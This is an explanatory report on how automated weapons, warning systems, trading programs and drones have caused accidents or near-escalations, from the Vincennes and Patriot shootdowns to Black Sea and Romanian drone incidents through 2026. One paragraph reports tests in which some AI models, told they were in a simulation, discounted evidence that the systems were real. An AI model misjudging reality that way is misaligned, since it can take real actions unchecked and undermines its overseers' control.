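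The first public account was also wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe said the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor, but Fogarty found that it was climbing inside the corridor. Fogarty relied on the ship's recordings and delivered his report 25 days after the shootdown. Iran called the attack deliberate, but it was exhausted after nearly eight years of war and accepted a ceasefire with Iraq about two weeks after losing the airliner. A stronger state with forces on alert might have responded before it received a correct explanation.

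### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The crew of the Vincennes misread correct data from their ship's system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air defence system produced the initial error, and its crews relied on the system's output.

Late on 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, and the Tornado's flight path fit them. The Patriot crew sent an identification friend-or-foe (IFF) query and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both people aboard the Tornado.

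The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found that the Patriot crew that shot down the aircraft had followed their rules of engagement. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Their communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture. The ministry calls the battery's operation "autonomous" because it was working largely apart from its headquarters, not because the weapon fired by itself.

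Commanders then added a safeguard that contributed to the next accident. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist with long experience of the system, explains that units stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready, which was supposed to allow a second look.

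On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare, but he either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which making the launchers ready also allowed them to fire. The first available launcher fired and destroyed an American F-18, killing the pilot. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

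The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's largely automatic operation did not suit a war in which friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriot wrongly shot down about one aircraft per 20,000 sorties, yet 2 of its 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. When real attacks are rare, a weapon can identify nearly every aircraft correctly and still have a large share of its engagements be mistakes. In a crisis over the Black Sea, most aircraft near an automated weapon would probably not be attacking it either.

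According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged in a briefing that earlier exercises and tests had shown that Patriot identified too few aircraft. Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 against relying on automatic mode, which engineers had adapted from Safeguard, a system for intercepting missiles in a nuclear war. After the shootdowns, a general asked him how crews could stay vigilant through 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom before one minute of panic.

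The Army briefing recommended manual operation, and the Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, but the board also accepted that defending against heavy missile attacks would require the automatic design. The United States cannot remove the risk simply by turning automation off, because slower defences might fail against a real attack.

### False warnings of nuclear attack

NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command, collects data from satellites and radars and sends its assessments to other command posts. In 1980 these included Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reports 147 conferences in 18 months at which officers assessed possible threats to North America. Over the same period there were four conferences at the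 next level, which brought in more senior officers. Nobody had ever called one at the highest level, which would include the president.

On 9 November 1979, software simulating a Soviet attack fed its data into NORAD's live warning system. According to a later release by the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that the false data ran for three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that no attack was under way. The warning sensors had detected no launches. After months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that investigators could not reproduce the failure and that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both.

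In 1979, people mistook an exercise for a real attack. AI systems can make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as an exercise. In September 2026, Anthropic, an American AI company, assessed non-military tests in which its models worked on real systems after its staff had told them they were in a simulation. Some of the models discounted evidence that the systems were real.

The 1979 alarm also damaged relations between Washington and Moscow. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Hard-liners in Washington won the argument over how to reply, and the United States replied that parts of his message were "inaccurate and unacceptable". A more open explanation might have reassured Moscow, but American officials treated the complaint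 as an attack.

The alarms of 1980 came from a faulty chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent test messages in the format of an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some zeros with twos. On 3 June, SAC's screens showed two missiles and then 200. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. It took this precaution even when it knew the data were ambiguous.

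The officers soon doubted the warning. Command posts were receiving different numbers, the pattern made no sense, and neither the satellites nor the radars had detected a launch. NORAD's screens showed no missiles because they received data by another route. One airborne command post in the Pacific still took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat. SAC ended its alert after 33 minutes, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to Carter.

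NORAD installed a software change to catch a repeat of the error, but the change failed on 6 June and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD then switched to a backup computer and stopped sending test messages that resembled attack reports. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with data direct from the sensors before alerting crews. Brown expected more false alarms and worried that repeated ones could lead officers to ignore a real attack.

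On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket exhaust and reported several American missiles in flight. UPI (2019) recounts that Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov received repeated warnings at a control centre near Moscow. He had only minutes to advise his superiors, and ground radars could not confirm or rule out an attack until any missiles rose above the horizon. He reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than the five missiles on his screen. His reasoning was sensible, but it would have failed against an attack that began with a few missiles.

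Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to launching a nuclear war in June 1980. But *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, says that the false messages nearly caused an international crisis and that the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 were preventable. Both views can be right, because a false alarm can harm relations without bringing a launch close. GAO reported in 1985 that NORAD had addressed the known problems but that false events had not stopped.

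The political scientist Scott Sagan is less confident about the human safeguards. The National Security Archive summarises his argument that nervous officers might have launched bombers if the alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or severe political tension. The record doesn't show whether he is right, because none of these alarms came during a confrontation like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

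The people who stopped the false alarms had more time than the crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries and, unlike them, could take reversible precautions such as starting engines. In the American cases, they could also compare the warning with separate sensors. The Vincennes also had correct altitude data on its screens, but extra information helps only if someone has time to look at it and is willing to change their mind.

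### Uncrewed machines out of control

Russia's S-70 Okhotnik is a stealth drone that weighs about as much as a fighter. On 5 October 2024, a Russian fighter flying near an S-70 shot it down over eastern Ukraine, and the wreckage fell in Ukrainian-held territory. Russia has not publicly explained the incident. Most likely, the operators lost control of the drone and the pilot destroyed it to stop Ukraine from capturing it intact. The pilot may instead have misidentified it, but that is less likely because the two aircraft had apparently been flying together. It is not publicly known how long the operators had tried to regain control.

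If the usual explanation is right, Russia was able to stop the drone because an armed aircraft happened to be nearby. Few militaries would send a fighter to escort every cheap drone. A pursuit near NATO aircraft could also cause alarm, because an approaching drone with a Russian fighter behind it might look like a coordinated attack.

In the summer of 2025, the US Navy had two accidents while testing small drone boats off California. In one, a boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix its software, another drone boat ran into its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. In the other, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the crewed support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him. Responsible Statecraft's *Are killer robot boats coming to save us?* attributes the crashes to technical problems and human error.

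Nobody was shooting or jamming signals in these tests, and the operators wanted the boats to avoid each other, but they still could not intervene in time. The accidents show that a machine can be dangerous even when it is unarmed and has not mistaken anything for a target. Because one purpose of testing is to find such faults, the accidents are not evidence of how often boats in service would fail.

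### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

The two federal regulators of American financial markets, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, investigated the crash together. Their report of September 2010 begins with a market already nervous about European government debt. It centres on the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The crash developed as follows:

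1. At 2:32 p.m. a large investment fund started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts. At about 2:41 they began selling to reduce their holdings. The price fell about 3% in four minutes.
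3. These sales raised trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. But much of the volume came from traders passing the same contracts back and forth. In one period of 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they had at the start.
4. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software automatically stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. The price steadied and then began to recover.
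5. Many firms' programs had meanwhile stopped trading individual shares, so few serious offers remained. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Prices had mostly returned to normal by about 3 p.m.

The fund's program followed its users' instructions, and each high-frequency trader had a reason to avoid holding contracts that were losing value. The harm came largely from how these programs responded to each other. Regulators traced the start of the chain of events to the fund's order, so the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law gives that order too little weight when it calls high-frequency trading the primary driver of the crash. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing orders he did not intend to fill, which they said had contributed to the crash. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to a form of market manipulation called spoofing.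 Programs that react to signals can therefore be vulnerable to false signals.

Stock exchanges introduced rules for halting the whole market after the crash of October 1987, but the fall on 6 May was not quite large enough to trigger them. In June 2010, exchanges began to pause trading in an individual stock for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. Regulators later replaced these pauses with limits on how far a price can move from its recent average, with a halt if trading stays at the limit. On 24 August 2015, this system triggered nearly 1,300 halts. Some of them made it harder to value funds that held the affected shares, so even well-designed halts can cause confusion when many occur at once.

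### Two booksellers and a $23 million textbook

In April 2011, two Amazon booksellers' programs drove up the price of a textbook, *The Making of a Fly*. The biologist Michael Eisen found the listings at $1.7 million and $2.2 million and worked out how this had happened. Once a day, the first seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, and the second seller's program then set its price at 1.270589 times the first's.

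Both rules had a plausible commercial purpose. The first seller wanted to slightly undercut its competitor. Eisen guessed that the second did not own a copy and planned to buy one from the first if a customer ordered it, so it had to charge more to make a profit.

Each daily round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. This is the product *ab* in the earlier feedback model, and because it exceeds 1, the prices rose without limit. The table starts from an invented price of $100 and applies the sellers' real multipliers.

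| Day | First seller's price | Second seller's price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $127 |
| 1 | $127 | $161 |
| 2 | $161 | $204 |
| 10 | $1,078 | $1,370 |
| 30 | about $125,000 | about $159,000 |
| 50 | about $14.6 million | about $18.5 million |

The second seller's actual price rose from about $2.2 million on 8 April to $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, almost exactly what ten rounds of multiplication would produce. The next day the first seller's price fell to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed, and the second seller's program cut its price to $134.97 in response.

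Either seller could have prevented the rise by setting a maximum price. The first seller could also have prevented it by undercutting the second by 21.3% or more, since 0.787 × 1.270589 is just under 1. The mistake was harmless because buyers could ignore an absurd price, but a military commander can't safely ignore an opponent who moves closer or switches on a targeting radar.

### How well these cases apply to opposing militaries

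The financial cases are the best evidence that programs can cause harm together even when each follows its instructions, but they are weak evidence of how such an episode would end between two armed forces. The five-second pause in 2010 worked because one exchange ran the E-Mini market and could stop every participant at once. Exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at extreme prices. Opposing militaries have no shared authority that could stop both sides, and nobody could undo the deaths of a crew.

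American commanders tried to pause their own Patriot missiles, but the pause failed, even though everyone involved was on the same side, because one officer misunderstood what his order would do. A pause between rivals would be harder, because each would need to know whether the other's weapons had stopped.

The Vincennes and Patriot accidents provide better evidence about misidentification, but each involved only one side's automated system, so they do not show opposing machines provoking each other. Human mistakes in reading the data, setting the rules or giving an order also contributed to both accidents. Greater autonomy might have prevented the Vincennes shootdown, since Aegis had the correct altitude, but it would have made the Patriot's false tracks more dangerous. The victims' governments also had unusual reasons for restraint, since Britain was an ally, the F-18 was American, and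 Iran was much weaker than the United States.

After the false alarms of 1980, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond with one of their own. According to the National Security Archive, an unnamed defence official could not rule out such a chain reaction and said he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as America's. The chain reaction would have moved at the speed of alerts and human decisions.

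## Encounters between American drones and Russian forces

On 14 March 2023 a Russian Su-27 fighter struck an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the United States lost the drone. It was the first physical contact between Russian and American military aircraft since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Nobody died, and the United States did not retaliate with force. A remote crew controlled the Reaper and the Russian jets had pilots aboard, so the incident is evidence of how the two governments behave after the loss of a drone, but not of how autonomous systems would interact.

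### The collision over the Black Sea

Two Su-27s intercepted the Reaper during a surveillance flight in international airspace southwest of Crimea. They stayed near it for 30 to 40 minutes before one of them collided with it, according to Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues' CNN report, *Austin says US will continue to fly drones over Black Sea*. CBS News' *Moscow will try to retrieve U.S. drone wreckage in Black Sea* reports that the jets made 19 passes, in which the pilots tried to douse the drone with fuel and hit it with their exhaust. One jet struck the propeller at about 7:03 a.m. Central European Time, according to U.S. European Command's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023).

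The collision was probably an accident. American officials told CBS News that the Russian pilot approached the Reaper from behind, where its propeller is, and meant to rise in front of it so that it would fly into a cloud of fuel, but pulled up too soon. One of them called it "just bad piloting". Another official, quoted by Defense-Aerospace from a reporter's post, described the jet as out of control. Deliberate ramming would also have endangered the pilot, and the general commanding American air forces in Europe said the collision nearly made both aircraft crash.

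The damaged drone glided at least 25 miles. An American official told CNN that the encounter took place about 45 miles from Crimea and that the drone came down about 70 miles from the peninsula. *Russian jet, US drone crash over Black Sea* (Gould, 2023) quotes the Pentagon's description of the drone as "unflyable and uncontrollable". Unlike in an ordinary lost link, the operators must still have had some connection, because they erased sensitive software remotely before the drone hit the water.

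Some accounts, including a Defense-Aerospace headline, wrongly call the aircraft a Predator. The MQ-1 Predator, the drone in Lin-Greenberg's war games, was smaller and cheaper, and the Air Force retired it in 2018.

Two days after the collision, the American military released 42 seconds of footage from the drone's camera. U.S. European Command's *Camera footage release from U.S. Air Force MQ-9 interaction with Russian SU-27* (2023) describes a jet approaching from behind, releasing fuel and passing overhead, which briefly disrupts the picture. The propeller is still intact. A jet then makes a second approach, releases fuel again and comes even closer. The camera feed then fails for about a minute, which the editors cut to ten seconds. When the picture returns, one propeller blade is damaged.

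The video shows the propeller intact before a very close pass and damaged afterwards, which is strong evidence of a collision even though the camera did not record the impact. The lost picture alone would prove little, because the first pass also disrupted the feed but caused no damage. The video is much weaker evidence of what the pilot intended, and it covers only two of the 19 passes.

### Conflicting explanations and the calls that followed

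Russia denied any collision. In a statement carried by TASS (2023), its defence ministry said the drone had been flying towards the Russian border with its transponders off, inside a zone Russia had closed for its war. The ministry said the drone manoeuvred abruptly, lost height and hit the sea. In the part of the statement published by ThePrint, it said the Russian jets had neither touched the drone nor used weapons.

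Some of Russia's account is compatible with the American one. Reapers usually fly without broadcasting their position, and the United States does not recognise Russia's closed zones. Russia's denial of contact is hard to reconcile with the video. On 17 March Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, gave the pilots state awards for keeping the drone out of the zone.

American officials disagreed about who had approved the harassment. Two told CNN that senior officials in the Russian defence ministry had ordered it, and one said there was no sign that President Putin or other top political leaders knew in advance. Three officials quoted in NBC Chicago's *Russian Leadership Approved Aggressive Actions of Jets That Damaged U.S. Drone* said the highest levels of the Kremlin had approved it. Two of those three said it seemed intended to push the drone off course or disable its sensors. All these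 officials were anonymous, and both accounts rely only on American intelligence.

Russian officials most likely ordered dangerous flying but not a collision. At a briefing the next day, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the intercept and the aggressive behaviour were intentional but that he was not sure about the physical contact (Rev, *Defense Secretary Austin and Gen. Milley Hold News Briefing*, 2023). Ukraine's security council secretary instead called the incident a signal that Putin was ready to widen the war. If the United States had retaliated, the escalation would probably have been accidental in origin, because no leader had ordered the act that destroyed the drone.

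Shoigu and the American defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, spoke by telephone on 15 March for the first time since October, according to AP's *Secretary Austin, Gen. Milley say U.S. has resumed contact with Russia* (2023). Milley also spoke to General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian General Staff, for the first time in more than two months. Austin would not describe his call. The Russian ministry said Shoigu had blamed American intelligence flights and disregard for the closed zone. It added that Russia did not want escalation but would respond "proportionately" to provocations.

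These calls came the day after the collision. A call during the half-hour or more of harassment might have prevented the collision, though perhaps not if senior Russian officials wanted the harassment to continue. The calls did let each government say that it did not want a fight. When a reporter asked whether the collision was an act of war, Milley declined to use the term and said, "Incidents happen." Russia's denial may even have helped, since it meant neither government was publicly defending an attack on the other.

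### The wreckage and the new flight routes

The search for the wreckage could have caused a second confrontation. Milley estimated that the drone lay under 4,000 to 5,000 feet of water and had probably broken up. The United States had no warships in the Black Sea, which Turkey had asked outside navies to avoid. The US Navy put a salvage unit in Europe on alert, but an American official said Russian forces reached the debris within about a day. American officials expected the Russians to recover some metal but nothing of intelligence value.

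The United States sent another Reaper to survey the crash site, according to *US flying surveillance drones farther south over Black Sea* (Liebermann and Sciutto, 2023). That flight caused no further collision, whereas the search for wreckage in the invented encounter earlier led to the loss of a second drone. In 2023, Russian commanders knew what had happened to the first drone and could control their pilots, while the commanders in the invented case could not reach their boat.

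Austin promised that American aircraft would keep flying wherever international law allowed, but the military moved its drone flights farther south. One official told Liebermann and Sciutto that this was "to avoid being too provocative". Sciutto (2023), in *New US drone routes over Black Sea ‘definitely limit’ intelligence gathering*, reported that the new routes stayed more than 40 nautical miles from Ukraine's coast, although territorial airspace extends only 12. The drones also flew higher. The greater distance reduced the quality of the intelligence, and satellites could only partly compensate because they spend less time over a target.

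A senior American military official worried that it would be hard to return to the old routes, and other officials feared that Russia might declare a wider closure. The change therefore reduced the immediate risk of another collision but rewarded the behaviour that had caused the first one. The withdrawal was only partial. A Global Hawk flew into the eastern Black Sea within days, and the Russian Defence Ministry (2023) said that a Reaper turned away from the Russian border on 27 August 2023 as a Su-30 approached. The ministry presented the turn as a result of the interception, but the drone may have reached the end of its planned route.

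### A missile near a crewed British aircraft

A much more dangerous encounter took place less than six months before the Reaper's loss. On 29 September 2022, two Su-27s intercepted a crewed British RC-135 Rivet Joint over the Black Sea, and one of the Russian pilots released a missile. The RC-135, which collects radio and radar signals, can carry about 30 people, so a hit could have killed far more people than any drone incident between Russia and the West.

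Britain's defence secretary, Ben Wallace, told Parliament the following month that the missile's release had been a malfunction, which was also Russia's explanation. Intercepted Russian radio traffic later suggested that a confused pilot had fired on purpose (The Aviationist, 2026). Kyiv Post describes a misunderstanding of orders from ground control. The Aviationist says the pilot fired two missiles and both missed, while Kyiv Post says one missile failed to launch. Wallace's statement that the fighter released a missile makes a complete failure to launch unlikely.

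If the later accounts are right, the pilot fired on purpose, though nobody in command intended him to. His mistake resembles the one in Iraq in 2003, when a battalion officer's order to make Patriot launchers ready unexpectedly let one of them fire. In 2022, nobody corrected the order in time, and only luck or faulty equipment prevented deaths. Britain then accepted an explanation that let both governments avoid treating the incident as an attack. It paused the patrols and resumed them with fighter escorts, which protect the crew but also bring more armed aircraft into each encounter.

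### Flares over Syria

The two militaries also met regularly over Syria, where the United States was fighting the Islamic State and Russia supported the Syrian government. They had kept a deconfliction channel open there since 2015. At his March 2023 briefing, Milley named Syria as one of the places where American and Russian forces operated close together, and said such channels were meant to keep them physically apart.

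The American-Russian channel for Syria did not prevent a series of incidents that July. On 5 and 6 July, Russian fighters dropped parachute flares in the paths of American Reapers. On 23 July, a flare struck a Reaper and badly damaged its propeller, but the remote crew flew it home. Flares damaged another Reaper on 26 July. The Russian pilots clearly meant to obstruct the drones, but they may not have meant to hit them. Russian officers accused the Americans of breaking the agreed flight rules, while the United States published video and called the Russian flying reckless.

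On 16 July, a Russian Su-35 also flew so close to a crewed American aircraft, a small MC-12 surveillance plane, that the MC-12 had to fly through the jet's turbulence. The United States said this put the four people aboard at risk. None of these encounters led to an exchange of fire. The damaged drones survived, the United States limited itself to protests, and its missions continued. The episode suggests that a direct line works well when both sides want to keep their forces apart, but does much less when one side is trying to interfere with the other.

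### Russia's warning in June 2024

In 2024, Russia objected to the American drone flights themselves. On 23 June, missile fragments killed four people in Sevastopol during a Ukrainian attack. Russia accused the United States of supplying the missiles and the targeting data. Five days later, its defence ministry said American drones were flying over the Black Sea more often and helping Ukraine choose targets. The ministry warned that the flights increased the risk of a direct confrontation between NATO and Russia, and said the armed forces had orders to prepare an "operational response", according to AFP's *Russia says US drone flights over Black Sea risk direct clash* (2024). The Pentagon said Ukraine made its own targeting decisions.

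This was a deliberate threat by a government rather than a pilot. It also shows why an unarmed drone can matter militarily. If Russian officials believe that a surveillance flight will guide a missile to Sevastopol, they may regard shooting down the drone as self-defence, while the United States would regard it as an attack in international airspace.

Austin called Andrei Belousov, Shoigu's successor as Russian defence minister, on 25 June, before the warning, and Belousov called Austin on 12 July. The Russian ministry said the second call dealt with preventing security threats and reducing the risk of escalation. American officials later told reporters that Belousov had raised a suspected Ukrainian covert operation, so the call may not have been about drones.

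The flights visible to the public then stopped. ItaMilRadar, a website that tracks military aircraft, detected no American drones over the Black Sea between early July 2024 and 17 May 2025, according to its article *FORTE is back over the Black Sea* (2025). The website says a Russian claim to have shot down a Global Hawk in early July was false, but suspects that something happened. The United States may have withdrawn the drones because of Russia's threat, or they may have kept flying without broadcasting their position. When a Global Hawk reappeared in May 2025, it stayed near the Romanian coast, about 130 kilometres from Crimea, according to Kyiv Post.

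### Iran's shootdown of an American drone

An incident between the United States and Iran came closer to a military response. On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy drone, a version of the RQ-4 Global Hawk, near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which the United States denied. People controlled both the drone and the missile that destroyed it. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility, though President Trump speculated that an Iranian officer might have acted by mistake.

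Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off. He said he had learned it might kill about 150 people, which would not be proportionate to the loss of an uncrewed drone. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead. Iranian officers said they could have hit a crewed American patrol aircraft nearby but chose not to, and Trump publicly praised that choice. Both governments therefore treated the absence of a crew as a reason for restraint.

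The case is less reassuring than the Reaper's loss because the United States came close to bombing Iran over a drone. The president decided late to call off the strike, and another president might have accepted the expected deaths. The case is also a limited guide to how Washington would respond to Russia. A strike on Iran carried no risk of nuclear retaliation, so Washington has stronger reasons for caution after losing a drone to Russia.

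### American flights in 2026

American drones were still flying over the Black Sea at the start of 2026. ItaMilRadar's *US RQ-4B FORTE10 Flies Its First 2026 Mission Across the Mediterranean* (2026) records a flight from Sicily on 6 January, and RIA Novosti's *Разведывательный беспилотник США летает кругами над Черным морем* (2026) reports another on 3 February. By early June, most of the visible American presence had gone. RTVI's *США прекратили разведывательные полеты над Черным морем вблизи РФ* (2026) relays ItaMilRadar's finding that American Global Hawks, RC-135s and P-8 patrol aircraft, which had flown there regularly before the war with Iran, no longer did so. British, French and Italian aircraft only partly replaced them. ItaMilRadar speculated that Washington might want more distance from the war in Ukraine.

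One American aircraft, the ARTEMIS II, continued to fly over the Black Sea. It is a crewed business jet that the company Leidos converted for surveillance. Vedomosti's *Американский самолет-разведчик совершил 79 полетов над Черным морем* (2026) reports that the jet had made 79 flights there in 2026 by 23 November, or about one every four days, citing an unnamed air traffic source quoted by the Russian state agency TASS. Sputnik's *US Spy Aircraft Flies for 9 Hours Along Russia's South* (2026) describes a flight on 10 September that started in Romania and followed the coast about 100 kilometres out. RIA Novosti's *Самолет-разведчик США закончил полет над Черным морем* (2026) reports another flight of more than nine hours on 3 December.

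Other American aircraft have begun to return. On 16 November an RC-135U, which analyses radar signals, flew over the eastern Black Sea, according to Nova's *Американски разузнавателен самолет отново над Черно море, НАТО патрулира с летящ радар* (2026). It disappeared from public tracking for about two hours. Because of such gaps, all these counts are best treated as minimums, especially those for Reapers. Even so, publicly visible American flights are now mostly crewed, the reverse of the pattern The Aviationist described in May.

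NATO still flies its own version of the Global Hawk from Sicily. On 20 November, one of these drones signalled a communications problem over the Black Sea for the fifth time in 2026, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti's *Разведывательный дрон НАТО снова потерял связь над Черным морем* (2026). At the time of the report, it was still flying back and forth at an altitude of about 18 kilometres. After each earlier case, the drone landed in Sicily. UK Defence Journal explains that Global Hawks fly largely autonomously on programmed routes while ground crews handle the sensors. Losing contact therefore may not change their course, but a nearby Russian pilot could not be sure of that.

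### Whether drones absorb confrontation or invite it

The outcomes in 2019 and 2023 support the view that confrontations are less likely to escalate when they involve drones. The United States lost two expensive aircraft without a death on either side, and both times it chose a response that killed nobody. Milley told reporters that incidents happen, which he could hardly have said if the Su-27 had clipped the tail of a crewed aircraft. Drones also keep crews away from pilots who misunderstand their orders, as one apparently did in 2022.

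A less reassuring reading is that Russian commanders take greater risks with drones because they expect little punishment. American officials called the fuel dumping unprecedented, but Shoigu decorated the Su-27 pilots and the United States moved its drone routes. From a Russian commander's point of view, the harassment had worked, and Russian pilots used flares against Reapers only four months after the fuel dumping. It is also unclear whether the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the 1972 rules for such encounters, covers drones.

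Russian pilots also endanger crewed aircraft. In April 2026, a Su-35 flew close enough to a British RC-135 to trigger emergency warnings and disable its autopilot, and a Su-27 made six passes in front of an RC-135, coming as close as six metres, according to The Aviationist. These flights were at least as reckless as many of those near drones, so the absence of a crew cannot fully explain how Russian pilots behave around drones. Comparing dangerous intercepts per flight for drones and crewed aircraft would help show whether it matters, but neither military publishes the figures.

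The evidence for restraint after a loss is stronger than the evidence that drones cause more harassment, but both effects can occur together. A drone removes only one side's crew from the encounter. If the Su-27 had crashed in March 2023, Russia might have lost its pilot and blamed the American drone. If a Russian fighter makes the same mistake beside a crewed ARTEMIS II, the United States will probably lose people, and its reaction to losing a Reaper will be a poor guide to its response.

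## Drone incidents around the Black Sea and the Baltic in 2025 and 2026

NATO's military spokesman, Colonel Martin O'Donnell, said in late November that NATO saw fewer than 50 incidents in the Black Sea in 2025 and "four to five hundred" in 2026 (CBS News, *How the Black Sea front in the Russia-Ukraine war*). The figures cover incidents with drones, mines and commercial ships, and can include both deliberate attacks, such as a drone boat sinking a freighter, and accidents, such as a faulty drone washing ashore. O'Donnell gave no breakdown by cause, so the number of accidents is unclear from these figures.

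Deliberate attacks probably explain much of the increase. CNA's *Russia-Ukraine war widens in the Black Sea* cites the shipping security firm Ambrey, which found that Russia and Ukraine hit 317 vessels in the Black Sea and the neighbouring Sea of Azov between May and October 2026, up from 74 in the previous six months. NATO may also be noticing more incidents, since in October it announced extra patrol aircraft, radars and drones for the area.

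### Drones over Poland and Romania

On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine. Polish, Dutch, Italian and American aircraft responded, and allied forces shot down up to four of the drones. One crashed more than 200 kilometres from Poland's eastern border. Poland asked for consultations under Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty. Many officials suspected a test of NATO's defences, because about 20 unrelated faults in one night would be unlikely. But a single cause, such as jamming or a planning error, could also send many drones in the same direction.

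Three days after the incursion into Poland, two Romanian F-16s followed a Russian drone for about 50 minutes without firing. The pilots had permission to shoot but judged that falling debris might hurt people, according to the defence minister in G4Media's *EXCLUSIV Ministrul Apărării Ionuț Moșteanu despre drona rusească*. Romanian law treats destroying an aircraft as a last resort. From July 2025, a military commander could order a drone destroyed, but only the minister could order the destruction of a foreign aircraft with a pilot aboard.

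Romania became less tolerant of drone incursions in 2026. On 29 May a Geran-2, the Russian-built version of the Shahed, hit a block of flats in Galați and injured a mother and her son. Romania closed the Russian consulate in Constanța. In July, Romanian F-16s shot down three drones in three days. On 17 October they destroyed two more over Romanian territorial waters (Euronews, *Romanian F-16s shoot down two drones over Black Sea, authorities say*, 2026). The first had been in Romanian airspace for only two minutes. NATO members were due to discuss deterrence a few days later at a special session that Romania had requested (Zoria, *Romania downs two Russian jet drones near Sulina*, 2026).

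The time spent watching a drone fell from 50 minutes to two partly because debris falling over the sea endangers fewer people. But this also leaves less time to find out whether a drone is attacking or lost. Russia did not respond with force to any of these shootdowns, and losing a few such drones matters little to it.

### The drone boat at Neptun Deep

Neptun Deep is a gas project about 160 kilometres off Romania's coast, in the country's exclusive economic zone. At 06:28 on 20 August 2026, a merchant ship reported a small drone boat drifting near the project's platform, where about 500 people were working. The coast guard sent a ship with a bomb-disposal team, but it would take at least four hours to arrive. Meanwhile, the crew of a tug pointed its stern at the drone boat and ran the engines to make waves that kept the drone boat away from the platform. Radu Miruță, then the acting defence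 minister, described the scene in Antena 3's *Ziua în care România a sfidat Rusia în Marea Neagră*.

Romania sent two F-16s with orders to fire. Its defence ministry first asked NATO to give Romania command of the operation, according to Fakti.bg's *Romania Came Close to a Military Clash with Russia*. Military officials warned Miruță that the mission was at the edge of what the law allowed, because the platform lies outside territorial waters. The pilots could not fly slower than about 350 kilometres per hour and had to avoid shooting towards the platform or out of the economic zone, Miruță said in DCNews' *Val de dezinformări cu drona de lângă Neptun Deep*. They fired three cannon bursts and reported destroying the target. They made that report about four and a half hours after the first alert, according to Focus.ua's *Румыния едва не начала войну с РФ в августе 2026 года* (2026).

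The coast guard ship then found a drone boat with no visible damage, not quite where its crew expected. For a time, Romanian officials believed there were two boats. *Cum explică Radu Miruță informațiile contradictorii despre drona de lângă Neptun Deep* (Ion, 2026) reports that the F-16s' tracking data, downloaded after the jets landed, showed there was only one. The pilots had hit it but not destroyed it. The bomb-disposal team confirmed that the boat carried explosives and blew it up.

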